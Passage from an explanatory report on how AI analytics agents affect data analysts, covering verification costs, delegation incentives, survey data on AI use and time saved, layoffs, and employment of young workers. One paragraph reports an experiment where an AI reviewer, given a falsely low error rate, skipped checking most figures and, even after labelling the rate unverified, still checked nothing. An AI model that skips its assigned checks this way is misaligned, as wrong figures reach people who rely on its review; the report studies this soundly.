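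A company can also use the wrong value of a. In the earlier invented test, an agent was right 95% of the time overall but only 59% of the time on retention. Someone who relied on the overall figure would skip the check. For a retention question, skipping it raises the expected time from 209 minutes to 420.

Lijo tested this kind of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo had planted an error in 30% of them. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave 3% instead, the reviewer looked up no figures in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was following the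 costs given in its prompt, so the result doesn't show how people would behave, but many companies configure AI reviewers this way.

A company needs to audit many answers to show that an assistant no longer needs checking. In the example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 9.1%. By Lijo's rule of thumb, the company would need about 3 / 0.091, or 33, thoroughly audited answers with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below that level. An assistant that is 95% accurate would get 33 answers in a row right only about 18% of the time, so the company would usually need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

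### When the checker doesn't bear the loss

The person who decides whether to check an AI's analysis often doesn't bear the consequences of an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs personal gains and losses that differ from the employer's. In the model, small changes in the AI or in the worker's skill at checking can make the worker switch abruptly between doing the work by hand, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one.

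In the running example, suppose an undetected error takes up 1,000 minutes of the company's time but only 400 of the analyst's. With a 70% accurate assistant, the analyst checks the work, and the company's total time is 172 minutes. With an 80% accurate assistant, the analyst saves time by not checking, but the company's total rises to 210 minutes. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar result, in which improving an unreliable assistant can, up to a point, lower productivity because people put in less effort. A company can avoid this by requiring checks on consequential figures instead of leaving the decision to the analyst.

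Companies also have to decide how much work to cover with one check. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts the report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, a person checks only the report. Each extra step lowers the chance of success. With 95% accuracy at each step, all three succeed about 86% of the time. But an extra step adds no checking time, so a company may give AI a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues conclude that gradual improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then move several steps to AI at once.

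When errors do not show in the finished report, the effort needed to check it probably depends on which steps AI did. A report based on the wrong table can look fine. To find the fault, an analyst has to go back to the choice of table, a step they were not supposed to need to see once AI handled the whole chain.

### More questions

When an assistant is 80% accurate and its work is checked, an analysis takes 88 minutes of an analyst's time instead of 240. Delegating therefore reduces total analyst time only if the number of analyses grows by a factor of less than 240 / 88, or about 2.7.

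Economists describe the response of demand by its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage increase in quantity when the price falls by 1%. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains that higher productivity leads to more hiring if elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. If analyst time is the price of an analysis, and elasticity stays constant, the example gives these results:

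| Elasticity | Growth in analyses | Change in total analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 39% less |
| 1 | 2.7 times | None |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 65% more |

The figure of 2.7 applies only if analysts handle every question. Suppose a team used to do 100 analyses a month by hand, which took 400 hours. Operators now put 1,000 questions a month to a 95% accurate agent themselves, and analysts check the 200 answers that matter most. Checking and fixing take an average of 64.5 minutes per answer, or 215 hours in total, so analysts spend almost half as much time as before even though demand has grown tenfold. To fill the original 400 hours, they would have to check 372 of the 1,000 answers. The demand for analysts therefore depends mainly on how many questions are important enough to check.

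### Which tasks remain

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans summarizes the standard account by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation displaces people from some tasks, new tasks appear where people have an advantage, and lower costs may raise demand for the product. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, lists the same three influences on employment. Counting the tasks AI can do therefore isn't enough to predict what happens to a job.

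The effect of automation also depends on whether it removes the expert tasks or the simple ones. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two US occupations that both lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from about $14 to $12.

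Analysts' pay could rise or fall, depending on which part of their work requires expertise. If writing SQL is simple but choosing the definition takes expertise, agents will leave analysts with harder work that fewer people can do and that pays more. If SQL was what kept others out, operators can now do much of the work themselves, and analysts' pay should fall. The earlier evidence on silent errors supports the first possibility, since most companies' difficulties lie in definitions and data selection. However, Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have declined simply because demand for their work ran out. In that case, more expert work would not protect analysts' jobs.

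Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that automating some tasks gives people more time for the rest. In their model, as Imas explains it, the value of a job's output is found by multiplying together the quality of every task, and quality is proportional to the time spent. Take an analyst who spends two hours on each of five tasks. If an agent takes over three, the analyst has five hours for each of the other two. The value of the output rises even if the agent does its tasks only 55% as well as the analyst did. But spending five hours on a definition instead of two doesn't make it 2.5 times better, and a report based on the wrong table may be worth nothing. The model explains why partial automation can make an analyst more valuable, but it probably overstates the gain for routine questions.

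Catalini and colleagues consider checking the scarce resource. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of producing an answer, while the cost of verifying one depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × time until the truth is known / experience

A company can recount January's retention today, but it must wait a year to learn whether a forecast of next January's was right. Experience helps people judge sooner, but they gain it by doing the routine work that AI now takes over, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". They don't estimate how fast the costs of production and verification are changing, and they count any check a program can do as production. The scarcity of verification they describe therefore applies to questions such as what "customer" means, while row counts and similar checks should keep getting cheaper.

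### Three predictions for analysts

The strongest case for employing fewer analysts is that companies can use only a limited number of answers. Babbage Insight's *Crunching of the Vast Middle* argues that five times as many insights don't create five times the value, because people need time to absorb them and act on them. Agents also let decision-makers bypass the analysts who used to interpret the data, which moves the work to those decision-makers and to the engineers who maintain the data. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a company may keep its most expert job while eliminating the junior one that did the automated work. The case for fewer analysts is weakest where operators can't judge the answers they get, which the experiments suggest is common.

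Companies might do more analysis with similar staffing, because people could ask questions they now skip when the answer would take too long. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted by Fortune (2026), expects demand for legal, consulting and financial services to rise as they get cheaper, just as demand for coal rose when steam engines became more efficient. Fortune objects that this happens only when the lower price leads to new uses. Reis (2026), in *Are Data Teams Cooked?*, recalls that companies once tried to replace data teams by buying tools that let employees build their own charts. Only about 25% of employees adopted them, and data teams spent their time reconciling conflicting dashboards. Agents are much easier to use, so more employees will probably adopt them. Analysts could then have more conflicting numbers to sort out, or fewer if the agents use approved definitions.

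Reis also argues for a shift towards definitions and review. The bottleneck moves from writing SQL to verifying the result, and an agent can't account for an old revenue table counting European refunds twice unless someone has documented it. The main weakness of this argument is that one good definition can serve thousands of questions, so the work grows with the number of metrics rather than the number of questions. But definitions need constant upkeep, as Anthropic learned soon after launch. In the example with 1,000 questions, analysts have 185 hours a month left after checking, enough to write about 60 test questions at three hours each. A company with many metrics could fill that time for a while.

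| Prediction | Total analyst hours | What analysts do | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer analysts | Fall, even as questions increase | Check a small number of important answers | Hours stay level where operators use agents heavily |
| More analysis, similar staffing | Stay about level | The same work, with more analyses per person | Question volume levels off, or operators stop involving analysts |
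| Shift to definitions and review | Could rise or fall | Write definitions and tests, and review answers | Time spent on queries doesn't fall |

The shift can happen alongside either of the other outcomes. A team that halves in size and spends its remaining time on review fits both the first and last rows of the table. A team of unchanged size could be doing more analyses or different work. Distinguishing between the predictions therefore requires records of how analysts spend their hours and how many answers operators get without an analyst, not just headcounts.

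## What surveys and job data show about analysts and operators

Companies rarely publish how their analysts divide their hours or how many answers operators get without an analyst. National surveys fill part of this gap by recording who uses AI for analysis, how much time people think it saves and whose work it replaces. Layoff counts and payroll records cover employment.

### Use of AI for data analysis

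A quarter of US business establishments now use AI, according to Goldman Sachs' summary of Census Bureau data, cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Employees report more use than businesses do. In August 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page of workplace results. Only 16% said they used it daily, but the share was 44% in technology and 29% in finance.

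Three surveys covered data analysis specifically. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,106 employed adults in July. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pooled answers that nearly 14,000 workers gave between August 2025 and May 2026. The Census Bureau asked households about AI in March 2026, and CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports the Bureau's figure for data analysis.

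| Survey | Who is counted | Share using AI for data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Workers who analyze data | 46% |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers who look for trends or relationships in data | 57.5% |
| CBS News, from the Census Bureau | All workers | 21% |

The Census figure is lowest because it includes people who never analyze data. The other two probably differ because Bick and colleagues showed each person only the 10 most important tasks in their occupation, while Epoch AI showed everyone the same 10 tasks. The 57.5% from Bick and colleagues therefore describes people for whom analysis is central to the job, and even among them, more than four in ten worked without AI. The 57.5% is an average of four surveys, the first from August 2025, so the share using AI is probably higher now.

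Bick and colleagues count market research analysts and marketing specialists as one occupation, and about 79% of people in it use AI for some part of their job. Of the 10 occupations with the highest AI use, this one is the closest match to data analysts.

Estimates for businesses vary even more. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists figures from 18% to 78% for November and December 2025. The 18% figure is based on counting every firm once, while the 78% figure comes from a different survey and weights firms by their number of employees. Suppose one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not. Then 10% of companies use AI, but 91% of employees work for a company that does. Neither percentage measures how many of the 910 employees use AI themselves.

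The U.S. Census Bureau's figures on AI use from before and after November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", and a company whose analysts used AI only for internal reports could reasonably have answered no. It now asks about "any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

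### What chat logs and surveys miss

AI companies also sort their users' conversations by task, which may measure how much of the work is data analysis more directly than surveys do. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because classifiers work from the text of a conversation, usually without information about the person's job. More than 15% of the OpenAI conversations are classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do it as part of other work, such as preparing a report. An analyst's request for help with a retention query could likewise be classified under "Design computer or information systems or applications", one of the most over-represented categories.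 The logs are therefore a poor measure of what share of AI use is data analysis.

They can also leave out the tools that matter most here. TechInformed reports that Google's study of Gemini conversations excludes Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and paid use through Gemini's programming interface. A company that connects its own agent to a data warehouse would normally use a paid interface of this kind. Google also cautions that a completed conversation doesn't show whether the task succeeded or saved time.

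Surveys can miss some AI use because people may not realize that a product they use contains AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower limit. Surveys also miss errors that respondents never noticed.

### Time saved and output

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers over the summer. A third used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In information and technology, 74% of workers reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 54% in banking and finance and 20% in hospitality. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, but Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population.

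Generative AI saves a modest amount of time across the whole US workforce. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives national estimates for May 2026 from the survey that Bick and colleagues run. About 45% of workers used generative AI. Its use took up 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. In a 40-hour week, that is an average saving of 53 minutes across all workers, or just under two hours for each worker who uses AI.

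The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar results. Of those who had used AI in the previous week, 31% said it saved them one to two hours and 30% said three hours or more. Only 3% said they lost time by using it. Epoch AI, however, found that about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Both findings can be true, since a person may lose time on one task and still save time over the week. Some people may also spend longer on a task because they now do it more thoroughly.

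These surveys don't count the time that colleagues later spend finding and fixing mistakes. According to Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. Light editing suggests that an email draft was good, but it is weaker evidence that an analysis was correct, because a reader can't tell from the number alone that a retention rate of 46% should be 40%.

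OpenAI's data team estimates much larger savings from its internal agent, two to four hours per query, according to VentureBeat. An employee who asked five questions a week would save 10 to 20 hours, enough to be in the top 9% in Lazer and colleagues' survey. The estimate makes more sense as the time the analysis would have taken by hand. Emma Tang, who runs the team, thinks the bigger gain is in analyses that people could not have done before. Those analyses may be valuable, but they don't free up any hours.

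If people put every saved hour into equally productive work, a 2.2% saving would raise output per hour by slightly more than 2%. The gain would be smaller if they spent the time on less useful reports. Lichtenberg thinks AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that US firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better, but successful firms may adopt more of it. Their result also covers every use of AI, so it doesn't show whether faster data analysis raises profits.

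### What operators now do themselves

In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common of these tasks, reported by 7.1% of respondents, or about 79 people. Reading work documents was second at 5.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI did not report whether those coworkers were analysts, or which kinds of analysis people still hand over. A sales manager who no longer asks an office assistant to total a spreadsheet counts the same as one who has stopped sending retention questions to the data team.

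Companies describe a smaller change. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms that use AI do so only to help people with existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Operators' departments are among the most likely to use AI. Of the firms that use it, 52% do so in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Only about 10% of the businesses in the sample responded, so the answers may not represent the rest.

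Employees also see limited change. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organizations with AI thought it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In Gallup's November findings, frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). If operators had widely stopped consulting analysts, collaboration would probably have declined somewhat. But the poll covered every kind of work, so it might not show a decline limited to data questions.

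OpenAI provides a clearer example of an operator doing what used to be an analyst's job. Tang described a user who noticed that two dashboards showed different growth in ChatGPT Plus subscribers. In a few minutes, the agent traced the difference to five factors, which she thinks would take a person hours or days.

Employers may respond to faster work by asking for more of it. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of people who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer now expects more from them, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people there use it. Demanding employers may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain part of the gap. Still, higher expectations fit better with the prediction that companies will do more analysis with similar staffing than with the prediction that they will need fewer analysts.

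The published survey results don't cover who is responsible for a wrong figure. At OpenAI, employees report incorrect results and the data team investigates. The operator therefore decides whether to trust a number, but the data team has to explain it if it is wrong. That team may not hear of an analysis until its figure is in a board report.

### Layoffs and total employment

Published layoff counts and payroll results cover broad groups of occupations, so they can't show whether companies now employ or advertise for fewer data analysts, business analysts or data scientists, or pay them differently.

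Changing job titles make analyst jobs harder to count. The standard US occupational classification has a category for data scientists but none called "data analyst", so people with that title can be classified under several occupations. A company that renamed its junior analysts "analytics engineers" would also appear to have eliminated its junior analyst jobs.

Companies have blamed AI for relatively few layoffs. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, about 5,000 a month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted a record 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Neither count would include a data team that shrinks because the company doesn't replace people who leave. The counts may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

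Goldman's own model, which is not limited to announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank sees the effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. That list, as Lichtenberg reports it, doesn't include data analysis, although some of the technology jobs might be analyst jobs.

How a company uses AI may matter more for employment than whether it uses it. In the study by Bonney and colleagues, only 2% of firms reported cutting employment. But employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into more of their business functions and invested in changing their operations. Once the researchers accounted for those differences, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not associated with a decline. Connecting an agent to the data warehouse is closer to building AI into a business function, while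 giving an analyst a ChatGPT account is closer to using it for individual tasks. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the declines, since firms that were already shrinking may have turned to AI to save money.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs is among people early in their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths.

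For every 100 young people in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. Had their numbers grown like those of other young workers, there would have been 110. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 89 / 110 = 19%

The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and so far it appears mainly in employment, not in base pay. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, which is one reason layoff counts can stay low while the gap widens.

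Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Evidence against it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap remains after adjusting for exposure to rate increases, and it kept widening long after rates peaked | Rates may affect hiring with a delay |
| Over-hiring in the pandemic | Exposed young workers had already returned to about their earlier relative position by November 2022 | Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use |
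| A slump in technology | The gap remains without technology firms and computer occupations | Other industries may have had slumps of their own |
| Differences in education | None that removes the effect entirely | The gap shrinks after adjusting for education |

Fortune (2026) reports another explanation from the economist Torsten Slok, who attributes weak entry-level hiring to a labor market in which companies hire and fire few people. That would hurt young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. It doesn't by itself explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than others their age, but it could if hiring slowed most at the firms that employ people in those occupations.

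Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data can't rule this out. When they account for each firm's overall hiring, their estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on how they set up the calculation. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. AI is probably part of the cause, but 19% is too precise a figure for its effect on young workers nationwide.

Research based on Danish government registers found much smaller effects. A September 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them below 1% and found no fall in demand for beginners. The US gap has widened since that review, but it was already about 15% by then, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference. Results from both countries indicate that AI had not caused widespread job losses, and they conflict only on young workers.

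If employment of junior analysts follows the US pattern, a data team would keep its experienced staff and advertise fewer entry-level jobs. Total headcount could stay almost level for years, and only a breakdown by age or experience would show the change.

### How beginners learn

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young people fell in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced people rose in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring.

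Data analysis needs both codified and tacit knowledge. Beginners can learn SQL from a book, but they usually learn that a company's `accounts` table omits deleted customers from working with its data. Routine queries used to provide much of that practice. Companies such as Anthropic and Spotify are now writing down what their experts know so that agents can use it, which turns some tacit knowledge into codified knowledge. Beginners could read those files too, though reading about a faulty table may not teach them as much as finding the fault themselves.

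So far, the youngest workers benefit least from AI at work. Among those aged 18 to 24, 25% told Lazer and colleagues that it saves them at least an hour a week, compared with 39% of those aged 25 to 44. The youngest were also the most likely to expect AI to have only a negative effect on their job, at 27%. Employer training may help. About a third of AI users had received some, and 83% of those reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of the rest, but employers may choose to train the people who already use AI most. Saving time also doesn't show that a junior analyst can recognize a bad join.

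A company could give beginners practice by having them recompute some of the agent's answers from raw data. But if the agent is right 95% of the time, a beginner would find about one error in every 20 answers. At four hours per analysis, as in the earlier example, that is 80 hours of work per error. Beginners would learn faster from a collection of the agent's past mistakes, mixed with correct answers so that they don't know which figures are wrong.
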